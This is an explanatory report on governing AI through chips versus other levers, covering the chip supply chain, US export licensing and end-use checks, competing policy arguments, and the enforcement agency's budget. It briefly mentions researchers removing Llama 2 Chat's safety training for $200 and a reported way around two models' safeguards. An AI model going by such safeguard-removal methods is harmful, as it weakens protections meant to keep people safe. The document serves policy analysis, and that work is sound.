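# Governing AI mainly through chips or through many levers

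## What AI governance can act on, and who enforces controls on chips

AI governance consists of the laws, policies, institutions and norms through which societies influence how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Compute governance is the part that works through computing power, meaning the specialised chips that run AI, the machines that make those chips and the data centres that house them. It became a major policy instrument in October 2022, when the United States barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to China. Governments also have other levers, or things they can act on to influence AI. Their staff, money and legislative time are limited, and people disagree about how much of these to devote to chips. Understanding the disagreement requires some knowledge of what goes into an AI model, how a chip reaches its user and what export officials do.

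### The inputs to an AI model

The AI models now in wide use are neural networks, which contain a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list three technical inputs to making a model: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the raw material, such as text and images. Algorithms are the procedures that determine the network's structure and how it learns. Compute, short for computing power, runs those procedures, and the word also covers the hardware that supplies it. All three depend on skilled people, whose contribution is much harder to measure. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from a new idea by researchers who had about as much data and compute as others before them.

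AI takes a lot of electricity and money. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rents data centres whose total capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects statistics on the industry. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of gross world product.

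Researchers measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Some capable systems need far less compute than the leading ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for a model like GPT-4.

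Developers use compute to train models and to run them. During training, thousands of chips, linked to act as one machine, process data and adjust the model's weights. Running the model, called inference, uses the finished weights to answer a question or write a program. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service gives billions of them. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already took most of the world's AI compute, and they cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 per cent of the division's workload.

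The distinction between training and running a model matters for policy because finished weights are a file. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it, and needs only enough chips to run it. A chip shortage therefore limits both how large a model a country's developers can train and how many copies its people can use, while a rule about training runs affects only training.

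### From a design to a rented server

The American company Nvidia designs data-centre processors and pays other companies to make them. Its products supply more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of the rest comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

The design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Lithography machines there print the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with this light (Closelooknet, *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?*, 2026).

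TSMC, in Taiwan, is the dominant foundry. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its market share at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9 per cent for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4 per cent for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. These figures cover every kind of chip that foundries make, including cheap ones for televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's share of production on the advanced processes that AI chips need.

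AI chips sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data quickly enough for the processor to be useful. Three companies make nearly all of it. Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, reported their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50 per cent for SK hynix, 33 per cent for Samsung and 18 per cent for the American company Micron. Samsung may since have taken the lead. According to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, the investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, though it inferred both numbers from Korean export statistics.

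Packaging joins processor and memory on a single base. TSMC leads here too, with a process it calls CoWoS. Zeng (2026) reported that the company had raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month. Demand still exceeded supply in the spring. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes chronic shortages, with orders spilling over to the packaging firms SPIL and Amkor and to Intel. Contract manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among them. Hon Hai, better known as Foxconn, is the world's largest contract maker of electronics.

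A few American companies own most of the servers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and that Google alone held about a quarter. Other owners include specialist cloud companies, the largest of which is CoreWeave, and projects supported by governments outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that these government-supported projects accounted for around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. The companies that use compute are often not the ones that own it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rent most of their compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from a competitor, xAI.

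A chokepoint is a step that AI developers cannot easily avoid and that only a few suppliers control. The early steps of this chain fit that description best, because one company makes the critical machines, one foundry is dominant, and three companies make the memory. After assembly, many more parties are involved, including distributors, resellers, dozens of cloud companies, and customers who can log in from almost anywhere. A government needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and a handful of companies to control the machines, but to control finished chips it needs to know which building they are in and sometimes who is using them remotely.

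### The levers

Governments can intervene in hardware at several points, and they can also act on the people, companies and money around it. Some countries lack a suitable body for one or more rows of the table.

| Lever | What a government can do | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Forbid or license the sale and servicing of lithography and other machines | Export-control agencies in the countries that make the machines |
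| Chip sales | License, limit or refuse shipments by buyer and country; keep a register of chips | Export-control agency, with customs |
| Cloud access | Make providers identify customers, report large rentals and refuse some of them | Commerce ministry or digital regulator |
| Developers' duties | Require notice of large training runs, safety tests and reports of incidents | AI regulator or safety institute |
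| Model weights | Set security standards against theft; restrict release or transfer abroad | Security agency or export-control agency |
| Research | Fund some lines of work; restrict publication or collaboration in others | Science funder, sometimes with a security agency |
| Electricity | Approve, delay or attach conditions to grid connections for data centres | Energy regulator and planning authority |
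| Capital | Subsidise chip factories or public computing; screen investments | Finance ministry or investment-screening body |

Governments already use several of these levers together. Sastry and colleagues count about $50 billion in chipmaking subsidies in the US and a similar amount in Europe, along with public programmes that give academics access to compute. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That figure was a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Chips get special attention because they are hard to gather in large numbers without notice (detectable), possible to withhold (excludable) and easy to count (quantifiable).

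### Export licences and the agency behind them

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. A licence is the government's permission for particular exports, often with conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles most export controls. One arm of BIS reviews licence applications and another enforces the rules. The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls* explains that the rules still apply after a product's first sale. They cover its re-export from one foreign country to another and its transfer between parties inside a country. They also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

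According to The National Law Review, whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the parties to the transaction and the intended use. The exporter first classifies the item. For AI chips, the classification depends on technical measures such as total processing performance, performance density (roughly, performance for a given area of chip) and the speed of the chip's connections to memory and to other chips. Ownership also matters, so Nvidia needs a licence to sell its stronger chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. If a licence is required and no exception applies, such as the one for certain shipments of replacement parts, the exporter must obtain the licence before the goods leave. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that it regulates dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also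 have military uses, and that relatively few exports of them require a licence.

The conditions on an export licence can affect whether a sale is commercially worthwhile. In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific customers in China, provided that the chips first went through inspection in the United States. Bringing them in for inspection counts as an import, so a 25 per cent tariff applies. When Nvidia issued its *2026 Annual Report*, it had earned nothing under the licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

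A buyer's account of what it will do with a chip is only an account, so BIS sometimes sends someone to look. It calls the visit an end-use check. The visit can take place before BIS decides on a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure in five steps:

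1. A specialist searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky transactions and proposes a target.
2. BIS notifies the company or its government, or both, and arranges the visit with the help of the US embassy.
3. An export control officer stationed abroad, or an agent or team sent for the purpose, inspects the site and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the findings and a recommended rating within five days, and a supervisor decides the rating.
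5. BIS acts on the rating.

A favourable rating means the buyer is using the item as the rules require, and no further action follows. An unfavourable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion (the movement of a controlled product to an unauthorised buyer or country). The specialist must then put the parties on an internal watch list and open a lead for investigators. If the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or could not be found, the rating is "unverified". The parties then go on the watch list, and BIS may also add them to its public Unverified List, which brings closer scrutiny of their later purchases. In more serious cases, BIS can put a company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to US exports.

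The auditors examined 676 checks relating to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, of which 544 ended favourably, 38 unfavourably and 94 unverified. Overall, BIS checks less than 1 per cent of the items exported each year, so the choice of targets is important. Specialists were choosing them by hand from spreadsheets, and while one looked at transactions up to a year old, another went back five years. Follow-up was also patchy, and 15 of the 94 unverified parties never reached the watch list. One company did not answer the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

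That audit did not cover AI chips, so its numbers do not apply to them directly. Picking targets for inspection is probably easier with AI chips, because a buyer of several thousand processors stands out more than a buyer of ordinary electronics. Judging how the chips are used may be harder, because an officer who counts the servers in a data centre learns where the chips are, but the customer who rents them may be in another country.

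### Where the next effort should go

Few people propose to govern AI through chips alone or to ignore chips entirely. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a particularly effective point of intervention, but also write that governing it "is not the whole story", and Heim and colleagues call compute governance one tool among many. The dispute is over whether, given the controls that already exist, additional officials, laws and negotiating concessions should go towards controlling chips or towards other levers.

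Choices about how to govern AI use up political capital, the limited support and attention officials have for getting a policy adopted and keeping it in place. An agency with money for ten new posts can hire people to inspect data centres abroad or people to test models at home. A legislature that will pass one AI bill in a session has to choose what goes into it. In talks with another country, a government can keep its chip controls and concede elsewhere, or offer to relax them in return for something it wants more.

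Whether to govern AI mainly through chips may depend on the government. The United States can withhold chips because American companies design them, and the Netherlands can withhold the machines used to make them. A country that has neither can still impose obligations on any developer that wants to do business there. The choice also depends on the government's aim. A government trying to limit how many large models a rival can train has good reason to start with chips, but one worried about a specialised model the size of AlphaFold 2 would find little trace of it in chip sales records.

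## Relying mainly on chips or governing through several layers

The most detailed argument for putting chips first is the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. It starts from the link between compute and capability. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors on its training task fall steadily as its size, data and compute grow. Developers have responded by spending more. The amount of computing a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so most of the enormous growth in training compute came from larger and more expensive collections of chips. Anyone who wants to build a leading model has to assemble such a collection, and a government can make that easy or difficult.

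Most product regulation lets companies develop what they like, then restricts the sale of unsafe products or holds the makers liable for harm. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI but think they will not be enough for the gravest risks. Officials would struggle to find every running copy of a model, and thieves who steal the weights will ignore rules on their use. A single copy can also do great harm, for instance by helping to design a pathogen whose recipe then spreads without the model. Some oversight therefore has to happen during training, and compute is the input that officials can track most easily.

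### Four properties of AI chips

Large-scale compute is detectable because it needs so much space and power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, linked to work as one machine, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A site on that scale needs planning permission and a grid connection, and satellites can usually photograph it. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield write in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that the tens of thousands of chips needed for advanced training "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously".

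Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object, and one customer's use of it leaves less for others. If a government stops a shipment, the buyer goes without. Ideas are harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method. Once people have downloaded a paper, removing the original doesn't remove their copies.

Officials can also measure compute by counting chips and checking their speed, memory and connections. AI data-centre chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so rules about them need not affect phones, cars or home computers.

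Sastry and colleagues add a fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, which strengthens the other three. A buyer refused by one supplier has few others to try, and officials have few factories to watch. Chipmaking equipment also comes mostly from a few allied countries. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes 89 per cent of the value added in this equipment to the United States, Europe and Japan. Concentration is the least secure of the four properties. Chips will always be physical objects, but competitors can reduce the concentration by building their own factories, even if it takes them decades.

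Governing AI through chips works much better for a cluster than for a single chip. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors for training but only a few to run. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and could sit in the back of an office. Governments can easily withhold or count chips at the factory, but each resale makes this harder. Barnett judges new production considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

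A smuggler who moves chips in small lots may go unnoticed until someone assembles them into a cluster. The cluster's building and heavy use of electricity can make it easier to find, but only if the local government is willing to look. Sastry and colleagues add that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Even when the site is known, it is hard to tell from the outside what the chips are being used for, since most large data centres mainly run ordinary software.

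### What chips would let a government do

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can give governments three capacities: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. One way to get it is an international chip registry, in which manufacturers would give every AI chip a unique identifier, and sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a shared ledger. Auditors could then look for missing chips and work out who was liable. Secretly making unregistered chips would be difficult, because nobody can build an advanced chip factory unnoticed. Engineers would still have to find a cheap identifier that does not damage the chip, and the registry would record who held each chip but not what it was computing.

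Allocation is the power to influence who builds which systems, and when. Export controls already do this crudely. A more ambitious proposal is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices, then sell or lease them at a pace they choose. In one illustration, the reserve's managers review the evidence every six months and, if AI is advancing too fast for society to adapt, release only half of what companies have ordered. The chips held back could be used for less risky work in the meantime. But the reserve would cost a great deal at the start, its chips would lose value as better ones appeared, and its managers would have unusual power over an entire industry.

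For enforcement, which covers preventing and punishing violations, the paper suggests changing the chips. A chip could communicate at full speed with a small approved group of others and only slowly with the rest. Customers could use such chips for ordinary work but could not efficiently link thousands of them to train a large model. A government might then sell chips to a country it distrusts without supplying a supercomputer. No such chips existed when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

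Hardware of this kind is not ready yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty proposed mechanisms and found that those most useful for checking compliance with a treaty were the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then the supply chain may be less concentrated. For now, a government that relies on chips must use export licences, customs work, company reports and customer checks, so the case for chips depends on how well those work.

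### The same tests on other inputs

Sastry and colleagues also graded data, algorithms, skilled people and finished models on the four properties. They did not grade electricity or capital, so the last two rows of the table apply the same tests to them.

| Input or output | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute | High | High | High | High |
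| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained models | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Electricity | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Capital | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Data and algorithms are poor levers because people can copy them at almost no cost. Skilled people are harder to classify. A government can fund their education or refuse them visas, but privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what else it can do, and citation counts are a poor measure of what a researcher can contribute. Barnett points out that few people can advance the leading edge of AI, so others might notice if a secret programme hired many of them. Researchers can also influence how AI is governed. When Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a US military contract, the company withdrew from it.

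Electricity is the closest alternative to chips as a point of control. Utilities meter it, and infrared cameras can detect the heat of an undeclared data centre. But Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling or financial simulation, and that nobody has published how often such a test would raise a false alarm. Smaller projects use too little power to stand out from ordinary customers. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or roughly the demand of 120 American homes. A government can refuse a grid connection within its own borders, but it has little influence over power stations elsewhere.

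Money is easy to track, at least when listed companies publish their accounts, but it is hard to deny to a state that wants to spend its own. A shortage of it also seriously constrains AI developers. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of more than $160 billion for each American company. Export controls and a shortage of capital both limit Chinese developers' compute, so a gap in compute does not by itself show how well the controls work.

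Chips stand out most clearly for excludability, because no other input lets a few allied countries deny a rival something it needs in bulk and cannot soon make for itself. On the other tests, chips are better than most alternatives but not unique. Electricity is about as easy to see and measure, and the supply of the best trained models is about as concentrated.

Trained models score high in the last column because only a few companies have the most capable ones, and a government can give those companies orders without controlling chips. American Action Forum reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyberattack abilities and a reported way around their safeguards. Such orders work only until a model's weights are stolen or openly released.

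### The argument from rivalry with China

The four properties would help any government that can use them, whatever its purpose. Recent American advocates of chip controls more often argue from their country's advantage over China. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate that talent, capital, energy, data and compute would decide the competition. Feith granted that China was strong in many of these but thought that compute, in which the United States and its allies are well ahead, would probably be decisive. Chhabra (2025) had similarly told senators that, of energy, talent and compute, China meaningfully lagged only in compute.

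Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the strongest language in favor of chip controls. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei describes chips and chipmaking tools as the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and calls refusing to sell them to China "perhaps the most important single action we can take". Amodei believes that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and that the critical period for AI will fall within those years, so a control that lasts only a few years could be enough. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the policy. Besides chip controls, the essay calls for limits on how democracies use AI against their own citizens, an international taboo on the worst abuses, and closer scrutiny of AI companies, presumably including Anthropic.

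This argument differs from that of Sastry and colleagues, and the two can conflict. A government that wants all countries to restrain dangerous AI needs China's cooperation, but a government that wants to stay ahead of China may have to do without it. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how an early interest in preventing misuse by anyone became a policy aimed at China. It blames chip controls for disrupting the semiconductor industry, adding to the danger over Taiwan, and blocking agreement on AI safety. The last claim is hard to prove, since relations between the United States and China were already poor. Governments should still consider the possibility, because one that uses its leverage to deny chips may not be able to use it again to obtain an agreement.

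### Limits that the advocates accept

Sastry and colleagues discuss at length where their approach fails. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and better hardware reduces the price of that compute. They reply that how much this weakens their approach depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters. If a government wants to oversee whoever has the most capable models, efficiency gains do limited harm, because the leaders use the savings to build even more capable models and still need the largest clusters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for chips with built-in controls, similarly argues that governing the frontier as it moves will probably be enough, without defending a fixed limit indefinitely.

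That reply is less convincing where the concern is a particular dangerous ability. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, that danger remains even if better models exist elsewhere. The ability becomes cheaper each year, until people can obtain it with hardware that no sensible rule would cover. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the large clusters that governments can control to develop defences first, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity. This plan is reasonable, but it relies on the defences for protection and on chip controls only for the time to build them.

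Governments cannot easily slow algorithmic progress by restricting chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps on compute would slow it dramatically, and that caps would probably have to work alongside other measures, such as legal frameworks.

Some dangerous models take little compute to train. The US executive order of October 2023 therefore set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. A lower threshold covers more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones of the same size. People can also make a finished model more dangerous at little cost. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who spent $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released openly. The researchers used one processor, so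 a rule about clusters would not have applied to them.

Denying people chips also gives them a reason to get around the controls. They may smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy larger numbers of weaker ones. Strict controls may gain time now but also encourage a country to invest in a supply chain that does not involve the United States, which would eventually leave American officials with nothing to withhold. Sastry and colleagues expect building such a supply chain to be extremely difficult, so the time gained could be considerable.

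The remaining concerns are about governments themselves. A registry of chips and training runs would hold commercial and military secrets in one place, making it a target for spies. Hackers could hijack a mechanism for switching off chips remotely, and officials or companies could abuse the power to decide who gets compute. The paper proposes excluding consumer hardware, restricting activity in advance only where the harm would be too great to compensate afterwards, and reviewing thresholds at least once a year. At cloud prices of the time, a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million, so a rule at that level would have affected only large companies. Cheaper training may eventually require a lower threshold, which would affect more people and make the concerns about privacy and power harder to address.

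### Three layers instead of one

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, an April 2026 comment from the policy institute Chatham House, draws a firmer conclusion from these limits: "any single point of control will be circumvented". It argues that smugglers get chips through third countries, that developers increasingly improve models without adding compute, and that success in AI now depends on how quickly people adopt it. But a chip shortage would slow adoption as well as research, because running models for a whole economy takes a great many chips, even though smaller models need less hardware each.

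A Chatham House comment proposes keeping export controls and adding three layers. Compute thresholds would limit the training of powerful models. Cloud companies would verify who was using advanced systems through their servers. Governments would also control access to inference, restricting who can run queries on a model, which queries they can run, and at what scale. According to the comment, evading all three layers would be significantly harder and more expensive for an adversary than evading one or two. It gives no estimate of the difference, and the claim is true only for an adversary who has to pass all three.

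A foreign company that wants to train a large model on rented American servers would have to deceive the provider about its identity and either keep the job below the threshold or misreport its size. It can weaken both obstacles by dividing the work among several providers, so that none of them sees a large customer or a large training run. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power and network data with 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but less accurately when the work runs across several providers. Thresholds in current and former rules also depend on developers' own figures, which regulators cannot independently verify. Splitting a training run makes it slower and more complicated, so the layers still hinder evasion, but less than three independent obstacles would.

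Now suppose the company has smuggled chips into a data centre in its own country. It rents nothing, American thresholds do not bind it, and nobody else controls the model it has trained. The three added layers do nothing here, because the export control was the only barrier on this route. They also do nothing about someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary external drive.

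The layers are more useful when each covers a route that the others leave open. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a smaller one to imitate its answers. Training the smaller model may take too little compute to reach a threshold, and the developer need not import any restricted chips. Limits on inference can at least make the copying slower and easier to notice. They could also stop a criminal from using a company's model to prepare an attack, which export controls were not designed to do. A government worried about these routes has good reason to add limits on inference, whether or not the layers together are harder to evade.

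All three layers depend on compute. The threshold is set in training operations, and cloud checks apply to customers who rent chips. Limits on inference work only while the best models' weights stay private and running those models takes more hardware than most users own. If a better algorithm reduced the compute required, developers could stay below the threshold, rent fewer servers and perhaps run the result on their own machines. Because one advance could weaken all three layers, they protect less than three independent controls would.

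Both approaches also share a political weakness. Chatham House says that the layers need coordination among allies and will last only while Washington, or Beijing, is willing to maintain them. In practice, its plan looks like a broader form of compute governance. Sastry and colleagues had already proposed thresholds and customer checks, and had discussed requiring developers to submit safety audits before renting enough servers for a large deployment. The two sides disagree about how much to trust export controls, but they would ask officials to do many of the same things.

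### Defences that do not need a chokepoint

Some critics want to move effort further from hardware. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are "brittle" because they rely "on a single chokepoint". They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For biological attacks, that would include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. For cyberattacks, it would include help for schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot afford good security, and payments to people who report flaws in their software. These measures would work whether an attacker had a smuggled chip, a stolen model or no AI at all.

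In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) challenge the idea that access to chips can be restricted tightly enough to support a system like the one for nuclear materials. Bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which few people can obtain. They argue that chips, by contrast, are smuggled, and that the firms that dominate chip production will not do so forever. They would rather work through standards organisations and the bodies that already regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications, and they add that pursuing an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency takes time away from that work.

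Horowitz and Kahn object that chips can be smuggled and that today's dominance in chips could be lost. Smuggling makes exclusion imperfect, but a buyer who gets some chips late and at a high price is still worse off than one who can order freely. Enforcement records would be needed to judge how much worse off. Losing dominance would be a larger problem, since a government cannot withhold what its rival can make. Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) repeats that point and adds that giving countries different tiers of access divides them. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay competitors, but ask what a government will do with the time. Their position here is close to that of Sastry and colleagues on using large clusters to prepare defences.

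Amodei and the resilience camp disagree less than they seem to about whether AI has a bottleneck, because they are partly talking about different things. Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no physical equivalent to uranium, and that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Amodei treats chips as such a bottleneck. A country may need an enormous number of chips to lead in AI or to run millions of copies of a model, while a small group may need very few to misuse a model that somebody else trained. Kapoor and Narayanan do not strongly object to using chip controls to protect a national lead, which they call a modest intervention, but they think the controls are far less effective at keeping dangerous abilities from spreading.

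Disagreement remains over whether defences can keep up. Amodei doubts it for biology, because a disease spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a large scale. He thinks prevention has to be the main protection until technology changes that balance. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where investment might allow defenders to match attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that governments can intervene at each of these points. If they are right, funding DNA screening would reduce the danger from every model, including those already on private computers. This funding would still help if Amodei is right, but it could not replace control over who gets the most capable systems.

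Resilience also requires more work from a government. An export rule needs one agency and can begin with an executive decision, although enforcing it takes far more. Protecting hospitals, utilities and laboratories needs legislation, funding, and cooperation among many agencies and private owners. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well, and suspect that controls on a few companies appeal to people partly for that reason. A country with little administrative capacity might therefore choose chip controls because it cannot manage resilience, even if resilience would protect it better.

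## The Bureau of Industry and Security and its enforcement staff

A government can impose an export rule quickly, but it needs staff to find those who break it. In the United States, most of that work falls to Export Enforcement, the part of BIS that investigates violations and inspects buyers abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that the unit had 299 positions, 25 officials overseas and a budget of $122 million (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked for 669 positions, 65 officials overseas and $301 million, and said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

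Those 299 positions cover all of BIS's export controls, and the same agents handle AI chips, every other kind of dual-use good, and some firearms and commercial satellites. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* put the average load at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent, far more than at comparable agencies. Kessler's figure is also for funded posts, some of which may be vacant. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 52 of BIS's 585 posts were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2024.

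### The budget request and Congress

US fiscal year 2027 started in October 2026. The request would nearly double BIS's total budget and more than double its enforcement unit's.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-agency budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| All positions | 585 | about 629 | 1,077 |
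| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |

The 1,077 positions in the BIS request for FY 2027 are almost certainly the total the request would fund, though law firms disagree. Torres (2026) reads the figure this way, while Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes the positions as additions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) quote BIS as seeking "$450 million and 1,077 positions". BIS worded its request the same way a year earlier, "$303 million and 830 positions", and the accompanying table showed that the 830 consisted of 585 existing posts and 245 new ones.

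The new posts also add up only if 1,077 is the total number of posts. BIS wants 290 more agents and 23 more support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, and 57 more analysts to generate leads and help prosecute cases. These 370 posts match the increase Kessler gave for enforcement, and the 290 agents presumably include the 40 extra officers abroad. Another 38 engineers and 40 people for tariff investigations bring the additions to 448, which implies that BIS has about 629 posts now.

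Congress has not yet settled BIS's budget. The House Appropriations Committee approved the full $450 million, an increase of 91.5 per cent, according to its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The same bill would cut funding for the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, by a quarter. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a bill that would give BIS $414.2 million, 76 per cent more than it has now.

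Neither bill is law. Fiscal 2027 began under a stopgap measure that holds agencies to their 2026 rate of spending until 11 December, as Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) explains. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that another stopgap was the most likely outcome and that the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March. BIS could then operate on its old budget for half the fiscal year, unless Congress made an exception for it.

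Congress was much less generous a year earlier. The administration asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, and a Senate committee offered $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). BIS eventually got $235 million, an increase of $44 million instead of the $112 million requested. Both committees now support a large increase, so export enforcement probably needs less political capital than most other ways of governing AI.

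Even with the money, BIS would need time to hire. GAO found that the enforcement unit added 76 posts between 2013 and 2024, growing from 171 to 247. The administration now wants to add 370 in one year. BIS last made an agency-wide workforce plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. GAO recommended a new long-term plan, and the Commerce Department agreed.

BIS's past growth is a poor guide to growth in its export enforcement. Of the 182 posts BIS gained between 2013 and 2024, 104 went to a new office that looks for foreign threats in American technology supply chains, such as Chinese software in cars. The division that reviews export licences went from 217 posts to 218.

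### Inspectors, computers and licences

Two accounts from 2025 described BIS's inspectors as thinly spread. In *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, Dorsey (2025) wrote that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region he called central to AI chip smuggling. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, cited reports of two inspection officers for all of China, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). Neither account is an official staffing record, and Dorsey was arguing for a bigger BIS budget while the policy group was opposing cuts to it. More than a year later, Kessler put the number of officials overseas at 25 without giving a breakdown by region, so Southeast Asia may now have more than one.

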